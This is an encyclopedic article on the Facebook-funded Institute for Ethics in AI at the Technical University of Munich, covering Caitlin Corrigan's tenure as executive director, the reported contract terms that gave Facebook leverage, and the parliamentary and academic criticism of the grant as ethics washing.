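# Caitlin Corrigan, the TUM Institute for Ethics in AI and the dispute over its Facebook funding

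## The institute, the Facebook grant and Corrigan's post

The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) is a research institute founded in 2019 at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), a public university in the German state of Bavaria. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, provided the founding money of $7.5 million (about €6.5 million) over five years. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics, is the institute's director. Caitlin Corrigan, a researcher in public and international affairs, was its executive director from its opening until some point between September 2025 and August 2026. She developed and coordinated its research and administration.

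The IEAI studies how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. The first of its aims is to write ethical guidelines for AI that hold across countries and disciplines. The dispute over the grant arose because such guidelines would address companies like Facebook. Facebook's software decides which posts its users see in their newsfeeds, which made the company one of the most prominent users of AI in the world and an obvious subject for the researchers it was about to pay. Critics asked whether those researchers could judge Facebook freely, and some asked what Facebook was getting for its money even if they could.

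### From the announcement to the opening

Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, announced the grant on Sunday 20 January 2019 in a speech at Digital-Life-Design (DLD), a technology conference in Munich. A company spokesperson told VentureBeat that it was Facebook's first investment in an independent centre for AI ethics (*Facebook backs Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with $7.5 million*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who directed applied machine learning at Facebook, outlined the arrangement in a post on the company's blog, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. He called the money an "initial funding grant", named Lütge as the institute's leader and wrote that the institute would look for other funders. He added that Facebook might share tools and industry expertise with the researchers.

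A day later, the university published *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which gives the sum as €6.5 million. According to TUM, Sandberg had confirmed the support in Munich to Thomas Hofmann, then a vice president of the university and by October its president, and to Lütge, whom TUM described as project coordinator. DW's *Facebook funds AI ethics center in Munich* (2019) gives €6.6 million, presumably because its reporters used a different exchange rate.

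The grant averages $1.5 million a year. Oscar Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new...*, expected it to make the Munich centre one of the largest and best funded AI ethics institutes in the world, which suggests the field had little money at the time.

Bloomberg's *Facebook Endows AI Ethics Institute at German University TUM* describes the company as "endowing" the institute, which is misleading. An endowment is capital that a university invests so that it can spend the returns indefinitely. Facebook promised money for the institute to spend within five years, after which it would need another source of income or a second grant. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), Lütge said he would use the money to hire doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts.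 He did not plan to create permanent professorships with it.

In January Facebook and TUM had expected the centre to open in February, but it officially opened on 7 October 2019. Dorothee Bär, the German government's commissioner for digital affairs, attended, and TUM presented its first research projects, which had about €2.3 million in combined funding, according to the university's press release, which appeared as AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019). Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who then directed the Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford, gave one of the keynote speeches, which the IEAI recorded. The grant's five years could have ended in January 2024, if counted from the announcement, or in October 2024, if counted from the opening.

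TUM has always placed the institute among social scientists, outside the departments that build AI systems. It first set the institute up inside the Munich Center for Technology in Society (MCTS), according to *Facebook supports research at TUM*, a university text now on the IEAI's website. The MCTS was a centre for social research on science and technology, which TUM had established in 2012 with support from the Excellence Initiative, a national programme of extra money for German universities. The IEAI's *Research Brief* (2020) for October of that year has the MCTS above the institute's name in its letterhead. In 2021 TUM merged the MCTS with its schools of education and governance to form the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology, and the institute moved with it. Older documents therefore carry the MCTS name and newer ones the name of the school.

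### Third-party funding and ethics washing

Third-party funding (*Drittmittel*) is money that a German public university raises from outside its basic state budget, including money from companies, foundations and public grant programmes. It covers both a gift from Facebook and a research grant from the European Union, so readers can't tell from the term alone how much say the funder has.

In July 2019, before the institute had officially opened, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government what it knew about TUM's contract with Facebook. The science ministry's reply is in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), a record of members' questions and the government's answers. The ministry classed the €6.5 million as third-party funding and explained that Bavarian universities decide for themselves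 whether to accept such money from a company, provided the company cannot influence the content of the research. It said this condition was met, but it had no copy of the contract and relied on what TUM had told it. The reply is therefore a good source for the rule, but it is weak evidence that anyone outside the university had checked whether the arrangement complied.

Facebook was a contentious donor because of its recent record. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Critics also accused Facebook of helping to spread genocidal propaganda in Myanmar. When Sandberg came to Munich, regulators were discussing a fine against Facebook for breaking a binding agreement on user privacy.

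Facebook was less popular in Germany than in other Western countries, partly because the Nazi and Communist past has left Germans wary about privacy, according to the news report *Facebook backs election integrity, AI initiatives in Germany*. "We need to earn back people's trust," Sandberg told the conference. BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook, Airbus and BMW Tackle the Future* listed the Munich grant among the initiatives she announced to that end, along with a partnership with Germany's federal cyber-security office on protecting elections.

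A charity announcement in a speech about lost trust raises the suspicion of ethics washing, in which a company uses visible ethical commitments to improve its image or stave off regulation without changing its conduct. Times Higher Education used the term more narrowly, only for attempts to stave off regulation. Facebook clearly hoped that its reputation would benefit, and Lütge thought this acceptable if the research did people some good. To establish ethics washing, a critic would also have to show that Facebook did not change its conduct.

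Research independence is separate from ethics washing, though the debate often conflated the two. Researchers are independent when they can choose their questions, reach their conclusions and publish them without a funder's control or pressure. An institute could have that freedom and still be useful for ethics washing if the donor benefited from the publicity and ignored the findings. So even proof that Facebook never interfered with the work in Munich would not rule out ethics washing by the company.

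### What Corrigan did, and when

Corrigan came to AI ethics from research on development and government. She holds a PhD in public and international affairs from the University of Pittsburgh, according to her IEAI profile, *Caitlin Corrigan, Ph.D.* She did fieldwork in Southern Africa on natural resource management, community development and corporate social responsibility, meaning what companies do for society beyond what the law requires. She has also worked for local and international non-governmental organisations through her own organisation, the Research Group for Sustainable Impacts, which designs systems for collecting data and evaluating projects.

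Some of this carried over to Munich. She co-founded the Responsible AI Network – Africa, led several of the institute's research projects as principal investigator and edited its series of research briefs. The October 2020 issue marked the institute's first anniversary with reflections on AI ethics from 19 experts, some of them partners in the African network.

Lütge, TUM and Facebook made the public case for the gift. Corrigan had earlier studied corporate social responsibility, and a technology company's gift to an ethics institute looks like a textbook case of it, but her research interests are not evidence of what she thought of this particular gift.

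As executive director, she was responsible for developing and coordinating all of the institute's research and administrative work, and for building a network of people and organisations concerned with the responsible use of AI. Lütge had a different kind of role. The IEAI's *Prof. Dr. Christoph Lütge* lists him as the institute's director. He has degrees in business informatics and philosophy, and was at TUM before the institute existed, having held its Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics since 2010. TUM's account of how Facebook confirmed the money mentions only him and Hofmann on the university's side.

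According to the IEAI's undated *Governance* page, a Research Selection Committee of three professors chose the research projects: Lütge; Sabine Maasen, a sociologist of science who directed the MCTS when the institute opened; and Eugenia Conceição-Heldt, who held a chair in European and global governance. Corrigan was not a member. An advisory board of outsiders, including a Catholic bishop, the head of Intel Germany and a human rights researcher from Warsaw, was to evaluate the institute's progress and recommend its future direction.

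This is slightly at odds with the institute's statement that Corrigan "has overseen the research agenda" since 2019. Most likely, the professors approved projects and Corrigan ran the resulting programme. She may still have influenced the choice, because whoever develops a research programme affects what reaches a committee. But Lütge and his fellow professors are the first people to look at when asking who accepted Facebook's money, or who had the formal power to approve or refuse a project on Facebook.

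In *Thinking about Ethical Use of AI in the Military* (2025), its notice for a panel discussion on 24 September 2025, the IEAI introduced Corrigan as its executive director and said she had overseen its research in that role since it opened in 2019. Four months before the panel, she helped present alignAI, an EU-funded doctoral network on aligning large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with human values, at the meeting described in the IEAI's *alignAI Kicks Off at the TUM Think Tank*. She was therefore in office for the grant's whole five-year term, whichever start date is used, and for at least most of a year afterwards.

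The end of Corrigan's time as executive director is harder to date. In the notice for a video interview about alignAI, the IEAI calls her the "former Executive Director" of the institute and the former coordinator of the project. The notice is undated but was online by August 2026, so she left within about eleven months of the September panel. The IEAI's *alignAI* (2026), a project page last edited on 26 February 2026, lists the project leads as Lütge and Auxane Boch, a psychologist who studies how people respond to AI systems and robots, and doesn't name Corrigan. She had probably stopped coordinating alignAI by then, and perhaps had left the executive directorship too, but a list of project leads is weak evidence for when she left the directorship.

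Boch has taken over at least part of Corrigan's work. The IEAI's *Q&A with Project Leader Auxane Boch* describes her as leader of alignAI and associate research director of the institute. Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency, says in its profile *Dr. Auxane Boch* that she also coordinates the institute's other research. These roles cover much of what Corrigan used to do, but neither organisation calls Boch executive director. The institute's notice about Corrigan doesn't name a successor or give her leaving date or next post.

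## How the institute and its backers defended the money

Lütge made most of the public case for taking Facebook's money. He gave the fullest version to Times Higher Education in February 2019, less than three weeks after Sandberg's speech. He gave a shorter one in *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, an undated page from DWIH New York, a German centre for research and innovation. A search found no statement by Corrigan about the funding or about working with industry.

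Lütge argued that AI raises ethical problems companies can't solve alone, such as how to organise accountability for AI systems and how much dependence on technology a society should accept. He had sat on the German government's ethics committee for autonomous driving, where people from the car industry told him they wanted help from academics and the state. He said Facebook's money would let researchers study these problems on an unusual scale, and work on actual algorithms and robots as well as abstract principles.

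TUM was already expanding its humanities and social sciences, and it presented the gift as a way to speed that up. If so, Facebook was paying for something the university already planned to do, which counts in favour of accepting the gift.

The strength of this defence depends partly on whether TUM had alternatives to Facebook's money. The federal government had no information on whether public money was available for such an institute or whether TUM had applied for any, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019).

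### A gift without conditions

Lütge told Times Higher Education that there were "clear statements" in writing that left the institute "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, and that he would not have gone ahead otherwise. He described the money to DWIH New York as a gift that carried "no obligations whatsoever" towards Facebook.

TUM likewise announced in January that Facebook was supporting the institute "without further specifications". In an October press release, which AIwire reprinted, it called the money a donation "not subject to any conditions or expectations". A Facebook spokesperson told Williams that the institute would not have to report to the company on the selection or publication of its work.

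Whether the money was a gift matters because the Technical University of Munich (TUM) has separate rules for gifts, set out in the *TUM Fundraising Code of Conduct* and *TUM Research Code of Conduct*. Both codes covered Facebook's money, according to the science ministry's reply in the Bayerischer Landtag record. The fundraising code, in force since October 2011, distinguishes donations from contract research, where a company orders and pays for particular work. Under the code, research at a donor-funded institute is free from the funder's influence, and TUM keeps the intellectual property. The German text gives donors no claim to use the results, though the English translation rules out only exclusive use. All TUM staff must follow the code or face disciplinary action. Lütge already knew this kind of arrangement, since the code lists his own chair as an example of a donor-funded post.

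The code is less absolute than the press releases. It commits TUM to respecting donors' "legitimate wishes", including wishes about the content of what they fund. TUM must also keep donors regularly informed about progress and account to them for the spending. These commitments are hard to reconcile with a donation free of all "expectations". They don't flatly contradict Facebook's spokesperson, though, because TUM can report on progress without asking permission to choose a project or publish a paper.

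The fundraising code also did not explicitly guarantee the freedom to publish. The research code gave some protection by excluding collaborations that would stop TUM from using its results in its own research and teaching. The university did not adopt a guarantee of the freedom to publish at all times until October 2023, near the end of the grant's term, when it introduced a new *TUM Fundraising Code of Conduct*. The new version also drops the promise to respect donors' wishes about content.

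Lütge's claim would establish independence only if the written statements covered more than the choice of topics. Researchers must also be free to reach and publish conclusions the donor dislikes, and a donor who can stop the payments or block an appointment has leverage even without influencing the research questions. As Lütge described them to Times Higher Education, the statements cover only how the institute may use the money. Outsiders could not check the contract's other terms in July 2019, when even the ministry had no copy. A later press report described a clause requiring Facebook's written approval for a change of director.

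### Temporary posts and other funders

Lütge defended the funding to Times Higher Education by pointing to his plan to spend it on temporary contracts. A university must keep paying permanent staff long after a five-year grant ends, so an institute with several permanent posts would badly need more money from Facebook. Temporary posts can end with the grant, so the institute would be under less pressure to win a second one, and so under less pressure to avoid antagonising Facebook.

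This defence works better for the university's budget than for the researchers. A researcher whose contract is about to run out has more to lose by offending a funder than a professor with a job for life does. An institute staffed largely by temporary researchers also needs new money to keep going. Facebook called its grant "initial", which left open the possibility of another. The fundraising code of the time gave ten years as the general term for donor-funded institutes, but Facebook had committed to five, so renewal would come up sooner.

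To show that temporary contracts protected the research, Lütge would need evidence that the institute could let Facebook's funding end and still keep the people and projects it valued most.

The case for the institute's independence depends on whether it had other funders. In early 2019 Lütge and Facebook could say only that the institute was looking for other backers. Their money would support the case if it arrived while Facebook was still a funder and was enough for the institute to survive a quarrel with the company. Public money would probably do more for independence than a gift from another technology company, which might share Facebook's views on regulation.

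TUM's research code may also have limited the choice of co-funders, because under it researchers should not work with competing partners on the same topic. A strict reading would have made it difficult to balance Facebook's money with Google's in a project on social media. It is unclear whether TUM applied the rule to gifts.

### Who sat on the advisory board

Lütge promised in both interviews that no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board, and he kept the promise. TUM's president at the time, Wolfgang Herrmann, appointed the board, as announced in the Technical University of Munich's *TUM convenes advisory board of the Institute for Ethics in AI* (2019). The release bears the date 6/3/2019, probably 3 June. The IEAI's copy of it lists six members:

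- Petra Ahrweiler, professor of technology and innovation sociology at the University of Mainz
- Anton Losinger, a Catholic auxiliary bishop in Augsburg with responsibility for bioethics and social policy
- Christoph Meinel, head of the Hasso Plattner Institute for digital engineering in Potsdam
- Hannes Schwaderer, chief executive of Intel Germany and president of Initiative D21, a German association for the digital society
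- Dieter Spath, president of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, and director of an applied research institute in Stuttgart
- Zuzanna Warso, of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw

Facebook's announcement had described a board with members from "academia, civil society and industry". This was consistent with Lütge's statement, since he had ruled out Facebook employees but had said nothing against other companies. Schwaderer of Intel is the clearest industry member. Intel makes chips that run AI systems, so rules on AI could have affected its business too. TUM called all six members "independent". Judging by their posts, they were independent of Facebook, but Schwaderer was not independent of the technology industry.

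How much the board could do is less clear. According to TUM's release, it would be "centrally involved" in selecting research projects and would apply strict rules in ranking the proposals. But according to the IEAI's governance page, the three professors on the selection committee decide and the board only advises. TUM may have changed the arrangement after June 2019, or the release may have exaggerated the board's role.

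If the governance page is right, Lütge's promise kept Facebook off a body that could not approve or refuse projects. The selection committee is then better evidence for his case, because none of its members came from a company. To use either body's membership to establish independence, he would also have to show that Facebook had no other way to influence the people who chose the projects.

Lütge could have put more emphasis on how the projects began. In June 2019 the institute invited scientists to propose their own projects in pairs that combined engineering with the social sciences. At least one member of each pair had to come from TUM. The researchers therefore framed the questions, and neither Facebook nor the board had to supply them.

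### Facebook's view of research proposals

Facebook did offer to comment on those questions. Quiñonero Candela wrote that the company looked forward to helping "offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which he thought would make them "more actionable and impactful". He wrote only that Facebook "may" share tools and expertise, but Times Higher Education made the offer sound firmer by reporting that it "will". The announcement doesn't mention access to Facebook's data, which would have been valuable to anyone studying its newsfeed.

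In a brief published answer, Lütge said researchers would share "opinions and views" with Facebook, "but with others too". This fits the IEAI's statement that it actively courts contact with industry as well as with academia and civil society. But his answer did not cover the proposals. Williams noticed the sentence about them and reported a TUM spokesperson's clarification that the researchers would be free to ignore the company's guidance.

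Facebook's offer to comment on proposals is technically compatible with Lütge's account that the institute was "entirely free", if its researchers really could disregard the comments. But the offer fits awkwardly with the Facebook spokesperson's assurance that the institute would not have to report to the company on the selection of its work, since Facebook could comment on a proposal only if somebody showed it one. The comments would also come before anyone had hired staff or collected data, when a project is easiest to drop. A researcher who hoped for a second grant might take even polite doubts seriously.

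To show that the advice was harmless, TUM would have to disclose which proposals Facebook saw, what it said about them and whether any went ahead against its advice. The 2019 statements describe only what Facebook hoped to do, and it may never have commented on any proposal.

### What Facebook wanted, and what it owed

Facebook gave much the same reason for funding the institute as Lütge gave for accepting the money, saying that AI "poses complex problems which industry alone cannot answer". The company said it chose TUM because the university ranked among the world's best in AI. It also cited Germany's prominence in AI ethics, giving the government's guidelines on autonomous driving as an example. Lütge had advised the government in that field. He also belonged to AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI, and Bloomberg reported that Facebook was one of its founding members.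 None of this is improper, but it suggests that Facebook could already have known Lütge's work when it funded him.

Bloomberg also reported that German lawmakers had criticised Facebook for failing to police hate speech and misinformation, and that the company had responded in part by helping to fund German non-profits that work against right-wing propaganda. The grant to TUM looks like another part of that response.

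Lütge acknowledged that Facebook would benefit. Chris Köver's *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* (2019), an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, quotes him calling the deal a "Win-Win-Situation". He told Times Higher Education that if the donor gained in reputation and the research also made algorithms fairer or safer for many people, "this is OK, and this should not be regarded as unethical".

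The argument is reasonable, but it addresses ethics washing, not independence. To support it, Lütge would have to point to real improvements, ideally in Facebook's own systems. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, took a similar position in the same article. He thought it "quite legitimate and positive" for industry to invest in research on ethics, so long as nobody treated the funding as absolving companies of what they might be responsible for.

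Lütge warned that Facebook could not simply say "here's the money" and carry on without acting on the institute's findings. He had no obvious way to enforce this. The gift came without obligations, which left the institute free to study what it liked but also allowed Facebook to ignore the results. Facebook's announcement did not promise a public response to the institute's recommendations, though such a promise would not have limited the researchers' freedom.

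He also conceded that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to help them avoid regulation, but said Facebook had made clear it was happy to accept government oversight. Facebook's assurance is weak evidence, because a company can welcome oversight in general and still oppose each particular law. A record of which rules Facebook supported and which it lobbied against would be better evidence.

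Lütge thought governments should be cautious about regulating digital markets while these were still changing quickly. He told DWIH New York that he favoured relying on ethical guidelines first. He was not against regulation as such, and thought the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, could become a model for other regions once revised. Still, his preference for starting with guidelines would have suited a company that hoped to delay new rules. Nothing suggests that Facebook's money produced this opinion, or that Facebook chose Lütge because of it. But a donor can get favourable research without interfering, by funding people who already agree with it, and written guarantees of academic freedom would not prevent that.

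## What critics objected to, and the replies

Critics made three separate complaints about the grant: that it bought Facebook good publicity, that it gave the company leverage over the institute, and that its terms were secret. The complaint about publicity came the day after Sandberg's speech. The detailed case about Facebook's leverage came in December 2019, when parts of the contract reached the press.

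### Buying a better image

Chris Köver's Netzpolitik article, *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, described the grant as a successful marketing measure. Köver noted that German media, from the television news programme Tagesschau to the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, had reported Facebook's commitment to AI ethics as soon as Sandberg announced it. Köver argued that the company had in effect bought a fairly cheap image campaign for €6.6 million.

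This publicity did not depend on any research, because it came in January and the institute didn't open until October. The opening brought more coverage. Computable, a Belgian IT news site, reported the institute's assurance that the gift came with no conditions or expectations.

But the grant also brought Facebook much hostile coverage, including Köver's article, and led to questions in two parliaments, which an ordinary advertising campaign would not have done. It is hard to say whether the grant improved the company's reputation overall.

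Social Democrats in the Bavarian parliament made a similar complaint in February 2019. In the motion *Zusammenarbeit der TU München mit Facebook*, Arnold, Flisek and colleagues (2019) attributed Facebook's "positive image campaign" to its falling share price and user numbers. They also brought up Facebook Research, an app that, according to media reports at the time, had collected data on the online habits of users including minors. They called it "more than questionable" for an institution that claimed to judge technology by ethical criteria to tie its research to a company that had plainly ignored such criteria. They objected to TUM's conduct as well as Facebook's because the university was lending the company its good name.

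The motion's sponsors also blamed the state. They thought company funding for research on AI ethics showed how far the state had withdrawn from funding science. This is only partly convincing. According to the Deutscher Bundestag record, the federal government had set aside €500 million in its 2019 budget to strengthen its AI strategy in that year and the following ones, and was already funding the Weizenbaum Institute, which also studies ethical questions about AI. Germany was therefore spending public money on the subject, though this doesn't show that TUM could have obtained any of it for this institute.

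Julia Powles, a professor of technology law and policy at the University of Western Australia, was harsher. She told Williams that some of the most challenging ethical problems in AI were "directly with Facebook", whose business she described as targeting people by surveilling their daily lives. She said funding research that "helps insulate" this business model was "smart strategy", but questioned whether it was ethical. The institute had not yet done any research in January 2019, so her criticism depends on a prediction that the research would shield Facebook.

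Other academics were more guarded. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology, who had worked with Lütge on guidelines for socially responsible AI, told Times Higher Education that universities needed to be "very aware" of ethics washing, but stressed that she did not know enough about the TUM institute to judge it. Alexander Filipović, a professor of media ethics at the Munich School of Philosophy, was concerned but said he trusted the university. Chatila welcomed such funding, provided that nobody treated it as absolution.

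Dignum's caution seems right for the time, since hardly anyone outside TUM and Facebook knew the terms. Filipović's trust in TUM as an institution was also reasonable, but there would be less reason for it if the university had described the contract inaccurately.

Köver was probably right that Facebook was buying publicity. Lütge did not really dispute that the company's reputation might benefit, and they disagreed mainly about whether this was a problem. People who think a university should never lend its name to a company with Facebook's record can condemn the deal on that ground alone, while those who care mostly about the research need to know whether Facebook could affect it.

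### What the contract reportedly allowed

Christian Kreiß, a professor at Aalen University in southern Germany, made the most specific case that it could. He had criticised company money in universities for years. In an interview with Wernicke (2016), *Gekaufte Wissenschaft* ("Bought Science"), he argued that companies expect a return on what they invest in universities, in the form of favourable findings they can use in marketing. The interview's introduction mentions lecture halls named after a supermarket chain and a consumer lender, and a Google-funded institute for internet and society at Berlin's Humboldt University. Kreiß was hardly a neutral reader of the Munich contract, but his report on it matters for the terms it disclosed.

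He described those terms in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. Facebook could stop paying after the first $1.5 million without giving reasons. The contract named Lütge as head of the institute, and TUM needed Facebook's prior written approval to appoint anyone else. Kreiß accused the university of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing arm. TUM and Facebook kept the agreement confidential, so the public knows these terms only through the press.

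The right to stop paying is the more important of the two provisions. By Kreiß's account, Facebook could withhold $6 million of the $7.5 million it had announced. At the exchange rate implied by TUM's figures, the first $1.5 million was worth about €1.3 million. The projects TUM presented at the opening had combined funding of about €2.3 million. If Facebook's gift was paying for all of them, the institute had taken on work it could finish only if Facebook kept paying.

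Such a clause can influence research even if Facebook gives no instructions and never learns what was proposed. Suppose a researcher proposes a study of how Facebook's newsfeed spreads false stories, and the director thinks there is a one in twenty chance that it will cost the institute the outstanding $6 million. The study then carries an expected loss of $300,000, which a study of self-driving cars would not. The director could slightly prefer the self-driving car study without being corrupt or even aware of the calculation.

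Facebook's right to stop paying without giving reasons makes this worse. If the company withdrew, the institute could not easily tell punishment from an ordinary budget cut and would have no stated reason to contest. But the pressure should weaken as the money arrives. With equal yearly payments, only $1.5 million would remain unpaid in the final year, although by then the institute might be hoping for a second grant.

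A good reply to this argument draws on the complaint about publicity. If Facebook gave the money to improve its image, cutting off the institute after a critical paper would have defeated that purpose. Journalists were already watching, so the threat of losing the money was less credible than it seems from the clause alone.

Still, the fear of bad publicity doesn't always protect researchers. Williams recalled that in 2017 a Google-funded think tank in Washington parted with a team of researchers after a senior member posted praise for the European Union's decision to fine Google. The post had allegedly angered Eric Schmidt, one of Google's most senior figures. Williams added that academics quite often decline to comment to journalists on issues that concern their funders. This is a reporter's impression, but influence of this kind would go unreported.

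The clause on the director applied to Lütge's post, not Corrigan's. As reported, it gave Facebook a veto over his successor but no power to dismiss him, so he didn't have to please the company to keep his title. To replace him, TUM would have had to find someone acceptable to Facebook or risk losing the rest of the money, and an ambitious candidate might have avoided criticising the company beforehand.

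This clause also has an innocent explanation. Public funders, too, award grants to particular researchers and often want a say if that person leaves, because they chose the project partly for its leader. But Facebook, unlike most public funders, was among the things the researcher was supposed to study.

The two provisions gave Facebook the means to influence research, but they don't prove that it did. To prove influence, a critic would need evidence that the company had used its rights or threatened to, or that people at the institute had dropped or softened work because of those rights.

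If Kreiß reported the terms accurately, however, they contradict TUM's assurance, in the release carried by AIwire, that the donation was free of conditions, because a requirement about who runs the institute is a condition. Lütge's claim covered only the choice of research, so it could still be true.

### A second agreement

Verena Osgyan, the Green politician who had already questioned the ministry in July, took up the leaked terms within a week of a Süddeutsche Zeitung article of 11 December 2019. Her written question to the Bavarian government, *Kooperation zwischen der Technischen Universität München und Facebook* (Osgyan, 2019), referred to two apparently leaked documents, a "gift letter" and a separate research and development agreement between TUM and Facebook.

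She asked whether Facebook paid in instalments and could withhold them without explanation, and whether it had expectations about staffing. These questions match what Kreiß reported. She also asked whether TUM needed Facebook's written permission to change how it used the money. Such a rule might only stop TUM from diverting the gift to another department, which would be harmless and even useful to the institute. But if it applied to changes in the research programme, Lütge's claim that the institute was "entirely free" would be false.

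The research and development agreement could matter more than any of this. Osgyan asked whether it committed TUM to work exclusively with Facebook on augmented and virtual reality, and whether the government saw a connection between the agreement and the gift. If TUM was also doing contract research for Facebook, it had more to lose from a quarrel than the €6.5 million for ethics. Pressure to please Facebook could then come from other parts of the university, even if Lütge's researchers felt none.

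A connection would also undermine the distinction between gifts and contract research that TUM's defence relied on. Under rules that TUM (2013) introduced for research with companies, a partner in a research and development contract can obtain the intellectual property by paying a 15% surcharge in advance. The fundraising code gives donors no such right. If Facebook had made the gift to win the contract, or the other way round, it would be odd to call the gift free of expectations.

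Osgyan raised all of this as questions, which are not evidence that the exclusivity clause existed or that anyone linked the two documents. She also asked whether TUM and Facebook had made the written gift agreement that the fundraising code requires and, if so, what it contained. TUM had disclosed so little that a member of parliament still had to ask this two months after the institute opened.

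### Who had read the contract

Nicole Gohlke and other members of the Left party put 16 questions to the federal government in a paper dated 29 January 2019, which the Bundestag published in February. They asked whether Facebook was a suitable partner for research on AI ethics after its data scandals, what dangers the government saw in outside funding, and whether ministers had known about the deal beforehand.

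The government answered on 27 February that it had not been involved and had no information about the institute's aims or its agreement with Facebook. It still said that raising money from business "does not call into question" the independence of research. That is defensible as a general view, since German universities regularly take company money, but it is not evidence about a contract the government knew nothing about. Ministers avoided saying directly whether Facebook was suitable, saying only that they attached great importance to people's control over their own data.

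The government also said that it was not responsible for such decisions and could not assess them. Under the German constitution, the states are mainly responsible for universities, and protecting academic freedom was up to the university itself. This was probably legally correct, but it left the question to Bavaria.

The Bavarian science ministry had already answered a question from Osgyan in January about how TUM would secure the institute's independence. It replied that Facebook was funding the institute without specifications and that influence by the company was "ruled out" (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*, 2019). It added that TUM planned to give the institute research staff and a managing director, presumably the post that Corrigan took.

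Parliament wanted more than this. In April, the science committee backed the Social Democrats' motion and asked for a written report as well as an oral one (Bayerischer Landtag, *Zusammenarbeit der TU München mit Facebook*, 2019). The full parliament agreed on 8 May. In a decision published under the same title, it told the government to report on the "details and background" of the funding. The report was to cover how the €6.5 million would be spent and how the government could guarantee that the money would not affect research or teaching "in any respect". The governing parties had a majority, so the motion could not have passed unless some of their members accepted it. They may have regarded a report as a harmless concession.

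Ten weeks later, in July, the ministry answered Osgyan, still without the contract. But its answer, in the Bayerischer Landtag record, is firmer than the one in January. It rules out "any influence whatsoever" by Facebook and concludes that the government has no concerns.

Osgyan had also asked how the government viewed the partnership while Facebook was in dispute with the Federal Office of Justice over the Network Enforcement Act, a German law on illegal content in social networks. The ministry replied that the resulting fine had nothing to do with the agreement or with university law. That is a fair legal point, but it hardly answers a question about cooperating with Facebook on ethics in particular.

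As a result, nobody independent had checked the terms. The federal government left the matter to Bavaria and the universities, the Bavarian ministry left it to TUM, and TUM had signed the contract. The ministry's own rule depended on whether a company *can* influence the content of research, and it is debatable whether a right to stop paying gives a company that ability. The reported contract complies with the rule if influence means giving orders, but probably breaks it if influence includes financial pressure. The ministry could not have judged this properly without reading the contract.

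Secrecy alone doesn't show that anything was wrong with the terms. Companies routinely keep research contracts confidential to protect their plans, and this could well justify withholding an agreement on virtual reality. That is a much weaker reason to withhold the terms of a gift. If the gift really had no conditions, TUM would have had little to lose by publishing the letter, and doing so could have ended much of the argument.

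Openness can also protect the professors. Guidance on third-party funds from TUM (2022) warns staff that German law makes it a crime to accept improper advantages, even for a third party, and that a professor's own institute can count as a third party. It tells them to take both the fundraising code and the research code into account. The reports about Facebook don't suggest an offence. But TUM evidently knows that outside money carries risks even when the donor means well, and both codes are of limited use to the public if nobody outside the university can compare them with the contract.

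### Evidence from other universities

Research on other universities shows that the dependence critics feared in Munich is common, but provides less evidence of its effects. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's earlier use of research money. They checked the funding of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The same was true of the smaller group who had published on AI ethics.

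TUM was therefore unusual mainly in how publicly it took the money. Facebook's chief operating officer announced the grant on stage, whereas a company's grant to a professor is rarely announced that way and the public may never hear of it.

The study did not test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions from unfunded ones, so it can't establish that the money changed their work. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. Whether smoking causes cancer has one right answer, and anyone can check whether industry-funded scientists were slower to accept it. Papers on AI ethics mostly argue for principles or recommend procedures, and honest researchers may well disagree about these. A bias towards a funder would be easier to find in what an institute chose to study, including whether it examined the funder's own products.

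## What the institute researched and who paid for it later

Two of the institute's first six projects were about social media. According to TUM's release for the opening, which AIwire carried, one was on how hate speech and fake news spread, and the other was on changing the behaviour of people who spread them. The remaining four dealt with self-driving cars, an AI adviser for doctors, the regulation and certification of AI software, and factory systems that adapt to workers' needs.

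### Research on social media

The first of the two projects studied online firestorms, sudden waves of outrage against a person or company. TUM wrote in the release that the platforms' algorithms "probably play an important role" in spreading them. The researchers planned to model mathematically how opinions form in large groups. They also planned to study who was responsible for firestorms and how to monitor them, which could easily have led them to examine Facebook.

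Most of the published work was about users. The web page for the IEAI's project *Online Firestorms and Resentment Propagation on Social Media* lists papers on misogyny, networks of "haters" and the vocabulary of outrage. One title, on the "ethical challenges for AI" of negative dynamics, suggests more attention to algorithms. In *Against the Others! Detecting Moral Outrage in Social Media Networks*, Strathern, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2020) studied firestorms on Twitter. They found that users say "I" and "me" much less when they turn on someone, and built three models that predict firestorms from language and from patterns of retweets and mentions. A platform could use this work to spot outrage early, but not to determine whether its own ranking system caused the outrage.

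The choice of Twitter may have been innocent. Researchers everywhere relied on it at the time because its data was much easier to get than Facebook's. Still, Facebook could have given an institute it was funding access to its data.

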